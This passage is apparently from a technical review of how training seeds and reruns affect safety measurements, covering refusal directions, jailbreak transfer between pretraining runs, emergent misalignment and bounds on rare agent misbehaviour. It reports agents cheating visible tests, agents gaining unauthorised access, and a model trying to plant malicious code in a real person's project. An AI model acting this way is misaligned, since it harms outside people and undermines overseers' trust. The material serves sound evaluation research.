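The features that do not reappear may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that, on average, about 75% of the features in one reappeared in another. Their dictionaries were half the size of the Pythia ones and they compared only the output weights, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 42%. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group of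 unstable features reappeared in almost none. Removing the unstable features hurt the reconstruction of the activations much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

The unstable features also occupied similar regions of activation space in every run. Many sets of axes can describe the same space. In three dimensions, one autoencoder might learn the three standard axes, while another learns a rotated set that includes the diagonal between them. The diagonal has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each standard axis, so it would count as a new feature under a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets describe the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by collecting features from several seeds and keeping those that reappeared most often. It reconstructed activations almost as well as the original.

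### Circuits depend on the prompts sampled

Circuit discovery is the search for the small set of a model's connections that perform a particular task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. A typical method estimates how much the output would change if a connection carried the activation from a different prompt, averages this over many prompts, and keeps the connections with the largest effects. A seed matters because it selects the prompts, even though the method usually has no random starting weights.

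Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this process on GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections found in both circuits by the number found in either. When they resampled the prompts with replacement, the average index was 0.561, about the same as for two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72. The average was 0.790 with newly generated data sets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts, though the paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks.

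Some of this instability comes from connections near the cutoff. A small change in the average effect can push one connection out of the circuit and bring another in, much as rounding can change the top token when two are nearly tied. But changing the method's settings could have a far larger effect. On one task, a different way of averaging produced a circuit with an index of only 0.086 relative to a typical one. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, a standard that their own average of 0.561 would not meet.

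Better estimates can reduce some of the variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces a method whose circuits overlapped at least as much across new draws of prompts as the standard method's did. Variation from rewording the prompts was harder to reduce. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, prompt templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Using more prompts from the same template would make its circuit more repeatable but would not reveal the other group's circuit.

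Circuits still contain real information. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which also uses the seed to choose prompts, reports an instability of 0.27 for discovered circuits and 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

### Does a refusal direction carry over to another model?

Researchers often summarise refusal as a single direction, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. This calculation has no starting weights, so within one model a seed can affect only the choice of prompts. If *n* is the number of prompts of each kind, *V* is the total variance of the activations around their average, and *μ* is the true difference between the averages, two independent estimates have a cosine similarity of about

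$$\frac{1}{1+2V/(n\lVert\mu\rVert^2)}$$

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, within one category of request, directions from repeated samples of 32 prompts of each kind typically had similarities of at least 0.95. By this formula, the similarity would be about 0.83 with samples of 8 and about 0.99 with samples of 128. Directions from different categories were less similar.

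Other papers report comparable results. *AnchorRep* (2026) extracts a direction from harmful prompts and refusal templates, and reports a similarity of 0.995 across five seeds on Llama 3 8B. *RAS* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.939 across five different prompt sets. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports the lowest values. Its resampling gave similarities of 0.7 to 0.8 in some early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, but more than 0.9 elsewhere.

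A model pretrained from another seed may use different coordinates in its activations for the same information. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another's activations worse than predicting their average would. McCann ran the same texts through both models and fitted the rotation that best aligned their activations. After this rotation, the autoencoder worked almost as well as one trained on the second model. Directions for steering one model's output also failed on another without the rotation, and tended to push the output the wrong way.

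McCann concludes that the two sets of coordinates differ by an essentially random rotation. That is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, that the autoencoders' output directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 across seeds before any rotation. In these models' 512-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.04. The rotation explanation is therefore less secure than the practical finding that a tool fitted to one model's activations can fail completely on another trained from a different seed.

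McCann did not test refusal, and McCann's models had no safety training. Chang and colleagues compared refusal directions between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. They found that a rotation could map one model's refusal direction into another model, but did not establish that the rotated direction was the second model's own refusal direction.

A high cosine similarity after fitting a map between two models does not show that a transferred direction works in the second model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) fitted maps between models with different architectures and found that even a random direction, once mapped, can have a similarity of up to 0.515 to the target model's refusal direction, because the map was biased towards that direction. A better test is whether adding or removing the transferred direction changes how often the second model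 refuses, compared with a random direction orthogonal to that model's own refusal direction. For a probe, the equivalent test is its AUC on labelled texts from the second model, but once those texts exist, training a new probe is usually simpler.

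## Would a model trained again fail on the same jailbreaks?

The answer depends on which stage of training the developer repeats. Repeating post-training with a new seed gives a model that fails on almost the same jailbreaks, though perhaps somewhat more or less often. Repeating pretraining gives a model that fails on a partly different set, even with the same seed. The evidence on pretraining comes from models of up to 1 billion parameters, because pretraining a larger model several times is very expensive.

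### Fine-tuning the same model with different seeds

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small data set. It can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much this effect depends on the random seed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general-purpose question-and-answer data sets, using five seeds for each pairing of model and data set. They sent each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled, which they call the harmfulness score.

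Fine-tuning raised the score substantially every time, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on the same data for the same time scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

Fraser and colleagues report this 9-point range when discussing their tests at temperature 0.7, where token sampling adds variation. With 440 requests and an average score of 0.775, sampling alone has a standard deviation of at most 2 percentage points, so five tests of one model would typically span no more than 4.6 points. The training seed therefore probably caused part of the range, though this was the widest of many ranges in the experiment.

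The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the two ranges overlapped. Fraser and colleagues warn that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model might have reached a different conclusion about temperature. The risk is smaller than the overlap suggests, because a researcher would normally test the same model at both temperatures, which would cancel much of the seed's effect.

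The random seed also matters when training is meant to increase refusals. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, and repeated three versions of the training with a second seed. At matching points in training, the two seeds' refusal rates differed by at most 4.1 percentage points on these requests and by up to 8 points (20 prompts) on 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Both gaps are the largest of 35 comparisons, so a typical gap was smaller.

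Changing the training data had a much larger effect than changing the seed. When López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless political questions that closely resembled the harmful ones, the refusal rate on such harmless questions fell from 32.9% to 4.2%. The largest gap between seeds on the same measure was 6.5 points.

### When the seed can change which method looks safer

A gap of several points between seeds matters most when two training methods differ by a similar amount. *SafeEvo* (2026) compares a method that updates only the parameters it has linked to refusal with one that updates the same number of randomly chosen parameters. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, with its spread over training seeds. The last column gives our estimate of how often a comparison of one run per method would favour the wrong method, assuming that the spreads are standard deviations and the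 rates follow a normal distribution.

| Model | Refusal-linked parameters | Random parameters | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5 ± 3.3 | 20.3 ± 6.0 | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11.3 ± 5.5 | 19.8 ± 3.4 | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 ± 2.4 | 12.6 ± 7.0 | 16% |

The paper's confidence intervals for these differences all exclude zero. But they come from resampling the prompts, so they show how the result might change with other prompts, not with other training runs.

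Larger effects are easier to distinguish from seed variation. In *DACE* (2026), another safety training method improved the main safety scores of Qwen2.5-7B by 10 to 100 times the standard deviation over three seeds. The method's scores for answering harmless requests and following instructions differed from a competing method's by no more than seed noise, so the paper does not rank the two methods on those scores. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a new training method reduced a small model's sensitivity to the prompt template from 23.8 to 11.9 points, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 1.0 over three seeds.

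Papers often use more than one seed for only some of the methods they compare. *HARC* (2026) reports three seeds for its own method but one for each competing training method, so the competitors' seed variation is unknown. *SHARD* (2026) sampled new responses from one trained version of each of two models because retraining every model was too expensive. It acknowledges that this is no substitute for retraining, because it measures only the noise from sampling.

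### Emergent misalignment with one seed but not another

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can cause bad behaviour on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to say it wants to harm people. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for this effect in 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two seeds. The models then completed 240 sentences three times each, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would".

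A judge scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. For each of the five models with a statistically significant effect on at least one seed, the table shows how many points lower the model scored when trained on insecure code than when trained on secure code.

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
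| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Three of the 12 models showed a significant effect only with seed 200, so a researcher who had used just seed 100 would have reported no emergent misalignment in them. The results differ less between seeds than this count implies, because Llama's effect of 0.99 counted as not significant while Qwen3-235B's nearly identical 1.02 counted as highly significant.

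All five effects were larger with seed 200. If the seed affected each model independently, all five would change in the same direction only once in 16 times. Perhaps the same seed put the training examples in the same order for every model, and that order influenced the size of the effects.

The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping fine-tuning after a model has learned the task but before it becomes misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 of 40 with seed 100 and at step 12 with seed 200. A developer who tested only seed 100 and then always stopped at step 24 would stop too late with seed 200.

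Some of the variation between test questions seems to come from earlier training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

### Separating a pretraining run from its data

To measure the effect of pretraining itself, researchers need several pretraining runs on the same data, all followed by the same safety training. Chang and colleagues used DataDecide, a public collection of pretrained models. They took three pretraining runs, each with its own seed, for each of 25 data recipes, which are text collections filtered and mixed in a particular way. They then post-trained each run with two seeds, which gave 150 models.

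Each model responded to 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times at temperature 1. The WildGuard classifier labelled the responses, and Chang and colleagues calculated the non-refusal rate for each prompt, leaving out incoherent responses. If a model refused 15 of 20 times, its non-refusal rate on that prompt was 0.25. The list of 3,212 rates is the model's vulnerability profile.

They compared two models by the correlation between their profiles. The correlation is close to 1 if the prompts that often break one model also often break the other, and close to 0 if the profiles are unrelated.

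Sampling noise makes profiles look less similar than they are. A model that complies with a prompt half the time might comply 8 times in one set of 20 responses and 12 times in another. Even a model compared with itself would therefore have a correlation below 1. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues split each model's responses into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones and measured the correlation *h* between the two half-profiles. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this into the reliability *ρ* of the full profile, which has twice as many responses. They then divided the observed correlation *r* between models *a* and *b* by the geometric mean of their reliabilities:

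$$\rho = \frac{2h}{1+h}, \qquad r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

For example, a correlation of 0.896 between the half-profiles gives a reliability of 0.945, which is typical of these models. On one data recipe, models from the same pretraining run had an observed correlation of 0.930, and dividing that by 0.945 gives a corrected correlation of 0.984.

### How much a new run changes the profile

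The table shows results for three kinds of model pair. The middle column gives the average corrected correlation. The last column covers prompts that broke one model in at least 90% of its responses, and gives the share that also broke the other model at least that often.

| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | Highly effective prompts that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run (new post-training seed) | 0.984 | 75.0% |
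| Data recipe only (new pretraining seed) | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. For all 25 data recipes, the correlation was highest between models from the same pretraining run, lower between models that shared only the data, and lowest between models that shared neither. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variance that one profile explains in the other, which is 97%, 66% and 61% for these three kinds of pair.

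Even models that shared neither the run nor the data had fairly similar profiles, because all the models tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests and fail on the strongest jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues removed this common pattern from the results for prompts that combined 300 harmful requests with 91 templates, which are reusable jailbreak texts with a place for the request. They estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects. On these prompts, the gap in similarity between models from the same run and models from different runs on the same data rose from 0.210 to 0.525. Models from the same run are therefore also more alike in which specific combinations of template and request succeed against them.

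An attacker who develops jailbreaks on one training run can still expect most of the best ones to work on another. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that broke each model most often and tested them on other models. Models from another run on the same data failed on these prompts 93% as often as the original model, and models from the same run failed 99% as often.

### Could the judge have caused the difference?

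WildGuard mislabelled many refusals as non-refusals. In a check of 400 responses from the 150 models, it labelled 55% as non-refusals, while two of the researchers labelled only 30% that way. It identified 98% of the actual non-refusals, but only 53% of the responses it labelled as non-refusals were correctly labelled. Correcting for these errors lowers the models' average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%.

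Such errors could make models from the same run look more similar than they are, because these models often write nearly identical responses and the judge may make the same mistake on both. To test this, the two researchers labelled another 1,200 responses from four models, without knowing which model had written each one or how WildGuard had labelled it. The correlation between models from the same run was higher than between models from different runs by 0.156 using the human labels, and by 0.203 using WildGuard's labels on the same responses. Neither figure includes the correction for sampling noise.

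The judge's errors therefore do not explain the whole difference, but they may exaggerate it. Each model gave only three responses to each of 100 prompts, so the 95% interval for the difference based on human labels is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294. The two researchers who labelled the responses also disagreed often, and the final labels matched those of the researcher who had registered the prediction more often than the other's. The other researcher's labels alone still gave a difference of 0.124.

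### Repeating a pretraining run from its own seed

To see how much the profile changes when the pretraining seed stays the same, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the 1-billion-parameter models twice more with its original starting weights and data order. They then post-trained all three versions with the same four seeds. The average correlation between models from different versions was 0.844. For the same data recipe, it was 0.985 for models from a single pretraining run and 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds. Reusing the seed closed only about 18% of the gap between those last two figures.

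The two reruns used the same hardware and software as each other, but their models still had a correlation of only 0.851. The differences in hardware and software between the reruns and the original therefore don't explain the result. The likely cause is variation in GPU arithmetic.

In a separate test, Chang and colleagues started three runs with the same seed, code and settings, and the runs' weights differed after one training step. The difference was about 0.00025% of the overall size of the weights, but it had grown to about 2% by step 100. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small differences can build up. After a full run of 69,369 steps, the distance between the original run's weights and the first rerun's was 94% of the distance between the original's and those of a run with a different seed.

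Other runs combined the initial weights of one original model with the data order of another. Their models had a correlation of 0.822 both with models that shared only their initial weights and with models that shared only their data order, compared with 0.823 between models that shared neither. Sharing only one part of the seed made no detectable difference, which fits the earlier finding that almost any small disturbance is enough to cause most of the variation between pretraining runs.

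Even the small benefit of sharing the whole seed is uncertain. It was absent on harmless prompts, where the correlation was 0.819 between models from same-seed runs and 0.851 between models with different seeds. All the same-seed runs repeated a single model, so repeating another model might give a different result.

GPU variation has much less effect during post-training. Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training of 12 models from the same starting weights and seed, changing only how the GPUs shared the work. The profiles before and after had a corrected correlation of 0.9999. The weights changed about a quarter as much as they do with a new post-training seed, but this had almost no effect on which jailbreaks worked. Post-training is much shorter than pretraining and starts from a model that has already done most of its learning, so small differences probably grow less.

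### How often a model fails and which prompts it fails on

The correlation between profiles does not depend on how often the models fail overall. If one model complied exactly 10 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their correlation would still be 1. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed the average non-refusal rate separately, dividing its variance among three sources:

| Source | Share of variance in the average | 95% interval |
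|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12 to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16 to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11 to 37% |

The data recipe affected how often a model failed much more than which prompts it failed on. The two kinds of training run combined still accounted for about half the variance in the average failure rate, and the intervals are wide.

A new post-training seed can noticeably change the average while leaving the profile almost the same. Chang and colleagues ran the last stage of post-training on another 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, with three seeds. The refusal rates on one set of jailbreaks were 52.9%, 46.6% and 48.1%, but the profiles for different seeds correlated at 0.981 to 0.989. The same prompts may also have remained the weakest in Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuning results, even as the overall score moved by several points. This is a guess, because they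 did not compare individual prompts.

Variation in the average also explains why 23.4% of comparisons between single models put two data recipes in the wrong order. By WildGuard's labels, a single model's average differed from its recipe's long-run average by about 3.4 percentage points, and the long-run averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across recipes. When the errors are as large as the real differences and both are normally distributed, a comparison gives the wrong order 25% of the time, close to the observed 23.4%.

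### The best attack often changes with the pretraining run

Researchers often test several attacks on one checkpoint and report which works best. Chang and colleagues ranked the 91 jailbreak templates on each model by average non-refusal rate. The best template stayed the same in 67% of pairs when the post-training seed changed, and in 27% when the model was pretrained again on the same data.

Each template's score is an average over only 5 to 24 prompts, so if two templates are almost equally strong, a little noise can change which comes first. This probably explains many of the 33% of cases in which the best template changed between models from the same pretraining run.

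Large leads also reversed between runs, so near-ties can't explain all the changes. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on another model from the same pretraining run only 2.2% of the time. It reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from another run on the same data, almost as often as on a model trained on different data (26.6%). Leads of more than 20 points reversed 8.9% of the time on another run, compared with 0.05% on the same run.

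These reversals are one reason to use several training runs in an evaluation that aims to compare attacks in general.

### Identifying a pretraining run from 50 prompts

The profiles are distinctive enough to identify which pretraining run a model came from. For each of the 75 runs, Chang and colleagues used one of the two post-trained models as a reference and treated the other as unknown. They then matched each unknown model to the reference with the most similar profile. This found the right run all 75 times, while random guessing would be right once in 75. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, it was right 98% of the time on average.

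The data recipe was much harder to identify. The profiles of four models from two runs of each recipe were averaged, and the averages were used to try to recognise models from the third run. This gave the right recipe in 24 of 50 cases (48%), where guessing would be right 4% of the time.

In principle, someone could use this method to find out which pretrained model a company built its product on. But the unknown models differed from the references only in their post-training seed. A company would normally use its own post-training data, which might change the profile much more.

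### Do the results apply to larger models?

Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern at three model sizes. The correlation was higher between models from the same pretraining run than between models from different runs, by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. When they replaced the safety examples in the post-training data with examples from other public sources, the gap for the 1-billion-parameter models was 0.178.

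All the models in these comparisons came from DataDecide and had the same basic architecture and post-training method. Repeating the study with much larger models would take a lot of compute. One 1-billion-parameter pretraining run took about 745 GPU-hours, and Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which each 7-billion-parameter run took about 15,000 GPU-hours on an older type of GPU.

A stronger model might also have a very different pattern of non-refusal rates. The models in this study complied with more than a quarter of jailbreak attempts, even after the correction for judge errors. If a model refuses nearly everything, most of its non-refusal rates are zero, and a few successes determine the correlation. It is unknown whether those same jailbreaks would succeed on a model from another pretraining run.

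### Differences that appear only after further training

Two models can also do equally well on a safety test and then respond differently to the same further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter model. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the model had already seen, and varied only the content of this text. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text containing harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. They then gave all six copies the same training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

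At that point, the web-text and safety-text copies were within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Lu and colleagues then trained both to give responses people would find more helpful. This lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points for the web-text copy and 24.0 points for the safety-text copy. The standard deviations over three seeds were 0.8 and 0.1 points, so variation between seeds can't explain the gap. Training the copies to solve a simple arithmetic problem lowered their refusal rates by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively.

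This experiment shows that matching test scores are weak evidence that two checkpoints will stay equally safe after further training. It doesn't measure the effect of randomness, because the copies differed in their text. Lu and colleagues did not test whether pretraining runs with different seeds also differ in this way.

The order of the text also mattered. In another test, two copies got the same web text and safety text in opposite orders. Later training lowered the average refusal rate by 21 points when the safety text came last and by 36 when it came first. In the earlier test, however, the safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in harmfulness between its responses and the other copy's.

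The safety-text copy's advantage was smaller when the added text was a smaller share of earlier pretraining: 9.1 points at about 1%, 3.0 points at 0.1% and 0.5 points at about 0.01%. The 3.0-point advantage had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so it may be noise. A few hundred million tokens at the end of a run of several trillion would therefore probably have little effect.

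## What can a few agent runs show about rare misbehaviour?

A single run can prove that an agent is capable of misbehaving, and a few runs can show that it does so often. But a few runs without misbehaviour are weak evidence that it is rare. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs has an 82% chance of showing no misbehaviour in a test of 20 runs. Agent runs are long and expensive, so tests tend to be small, and the runs vary in more ways than chatbot responses do.

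### How one token becomes a different action

Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a loop. In each round *r*, the model generates text, a program converts the text into an action *A* such as a search or a command, and a tool carries out the action. The result, or observation *O*, joins the text that the model receives in the next round. It depends on both the action and the state of the outside world, *E*:

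$$O_r = \mathcal{E}(A_r;\,E_r)$$

In a chatbot, one different token can change only the rest of the response, but in an agent it can also change the action, after which the model continues from different information.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on the same task produced identical text for 93 tokens. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

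Such differences have more chances to occur in a longer task. Suppose that at each step, two runs that have matched so far have a 2% chance of taking different actions. They would match throughout a 10-step task 82% of the time, but throughout a 31-step task only 53% of the time. The runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected averaged 31 tool calls.

This growth has a limit, because different actions can lead to the same outcome and a pass-or-fail result can't vary more than a coin toss. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, reports the most variation on complex tasks across several applications and the least on simple tasks in one application. On one task, one of three runs earned no points, while another completed a stage of the work and then stalled.

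### Variation from the outside world and other agents

Even with a fixed seed, a web page can change between runs, a database can gain a row, a request can time out, and the clock will show a different time. A tester can record the tool results from one run and replay them, but the recording contains no result for an action that the original run didn't take. A simulator can generate a plausible result for that action, but a simulator that is itself a language model adds its own randomness.

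Other agents can change behaviour much more than a slow web page does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested 20,111 agents built on six models. Some worked in teams that shared a record of submitted solutions. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

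Ten agents that share a record are not ten independent runs, because one agent cheating early can determine what most of the others do.

### How much do agent scores vary between runs?

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with two scaffolds (the programs that run the agent loop) and two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, which gave 60,000 runs. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the combination. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

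Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. For Qwen3-32B with one scaffold, their standard deviation was 0.7 points at temperature 0.6 and 1.2 at temperature 0. Temperature 0 did delay the point where runs first differed. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming, the median point moved from token 5 to token 56, which is still very early in an agent's run.

Results on individual tasks varied far more than the overall score. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so 37.4% of tasks had mixed results. By the same calculation as for refusals over five seeds, two full runs would have different results on 15 to 22% of all tasks. The standard deviation of the overall score was only 1.5 points because most of the gains and losses between runs cancel.

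Rare misbehaviour is harder to measure than success on programming tasks because a small test produces so few cases of it. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, a test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of producing no cases, a 37% chance of producing one and a 26% chance of producing two or more. Three laboratories could run the same test on the same agent and report rates of 0%, 1% and 2%.

### What a clean test rules out

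If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. So 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. The table shows what to expect at several true failure rates, both in a test of 300 runs and in 1,000 runs after deployment.

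| True failure rate | Chance that all 300 test runs are clean | Expected failures in 1,000 deployed runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10 | more than 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 0.1 | 10% |

An agent that misbehaves in 0.1% of runs will usually pass a test of only a few runs, but it will probably misbehave at least once in its first 1,000 deployed runs.

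The bound assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of the same task may not be independent. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) gave agents 30 tasks in finding and checking security flaws in a closed test environment. They ran each task with five seeds, for a total of 150 runs per condition, and recorded no unsafe actions by either the official version of Gemma 4 31B or a version modified to refuse less.

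If the 150 runs are independent, the upper bound is 2%. But if the task determines whether an agent does something unsafe, all five seeds give the same result. The test then has only 30 independent results, and the bound for new tasks of the same kind is about 10%. The right bound is probably between these two. The official model also completed only 0.7% of the tasks, and the modified one 14.0%, so these results are weak evidence about a more capable agent that gets further into a task.

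A run that looks clean may also contain a failure that nobody detected. If a monitor catches a share *s* of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* apparently clean runs rises to about 3/(*ns*). If the monitor catches half of the failures, 300 apparently clean runs are compatible with a 2% failure rate.

A search can also miss failures by leaving out some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic later noticed that the scan had left out a set of transcripts from agents with internet access, and found a fourth incident among them. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful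 failure rate, because most of those agents probably had no access to outside systems and so could not have failed in this way.

The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw no spontaneous attempts by two Claude models to sabotage safety research. But it cautions that the models may have behaved differently because they recognised the test, and that it tried only a limited number of scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

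### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate risks too rare to appear in a small test. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. Most prompts have a tiny *p*, so the risk comes mainly from the few prompts with the highest *p*, and a larger set of prompts is likely to include some with an even higher *p*.

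The method converts each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. It then assumes that above some high score, the share of prompts exceeding a given score falls exponentially as that score rises. This is a common result in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. It implies that multiplying the number of prompts by ten always adds the same amount to the highest expected score. If *p*<sub>m</sub> is the highest probability expected among *m* prompts, then the highest among a larger number *n* is given by

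$$\ln p_n = \left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{\beta}\ln p_m$$

where *β* describes how slowly the tail falls and comes from the highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test prompts has a *p* of one in a million and *β* is 0.1. The worst of a million prompts should then have a *p* of about 0.1%. This forecast is sensitive to *β*, and would be 0.006% with a *β* of 0.05 and 0.7% with a *β* of 0.15.

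Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had used to make them. The behaviours they forecast included help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions. The forecasts depend on deployment prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts, and on the tail keeping the same shape beyond the range tested. Feng and colleagues later tested a related idea with the jailbreak forecasts described earlier, but they used a different formula and looked at repeated attempts on the same requests.

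Such a method is harder to apply to agents. For one exact output, a tester can multiply the token probabilities and calculate a *p* of one in a million without ever seeing that output. An agent can cheat in many ways, with tool results between its steps, so the tester has to estimate *p* by running each scenario repeatedly. With five runs per scenario, the lowest estimate above zero is 20%, which is far too coarse to estimate the shape of the tail.

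### Replaying the AISI incident

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, so the other models did so in only 1 of their 79.

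The rate for Mythos 5 was therefore 21%, with a 95% interval of 11 to 35%. A gap this large between Mythos 5 and the other models combined would rarely arise by chance. But the most serious event, an attempt to insert malicious code into a real person's software project, occurred in only one of the 43 runs, a rate of 2.3% with an interval of 0.4 to 12%.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that event for AISI in a simulation. They started from a summary of the agent's work just before it submitted the malicious code and added between 0 and 16 clarifications, such as evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran 225 replays for each model, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification, and recorded whether the agent continued the attack.

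Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 replays. The bound for clean tests also applies when every replay shows the behaviour, so the true rate of continuing was at least 89%. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with an interval from 4 to 30%). Twenty-five replays are enough to show that the instruction made a big difference, but too few to estimate the remaining attack rate precisely.

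Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in 225 replays, which puts an upper bound of 1.3% on the rate at which it would do so. For any one level of clarification, the upper bound is 11%, because each level had only 25 replays.

The replay turned one event into a rate, but it is the rate at which an agent continues an attack that is already under way. The overall chance of an attack is

$$P(\text{attack}) = P(\text{reaches this point})\times P(\text{continues}\mid\text{reaches this point})$$

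More replays make the estimate of the second factor more precise but don't improve the estimate of the first, which still rests on one event in 43 runs. The replays also all start from the same history, which Mythos 5 produced. Another model might continue from that point but be much less likely to reach it by itself.

### Eight models in 100 other scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. They counted how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. We calculated the intervals in the table, treating all runs as independent. For models with no attacks, the table gives the upper bound of 3/*n*.

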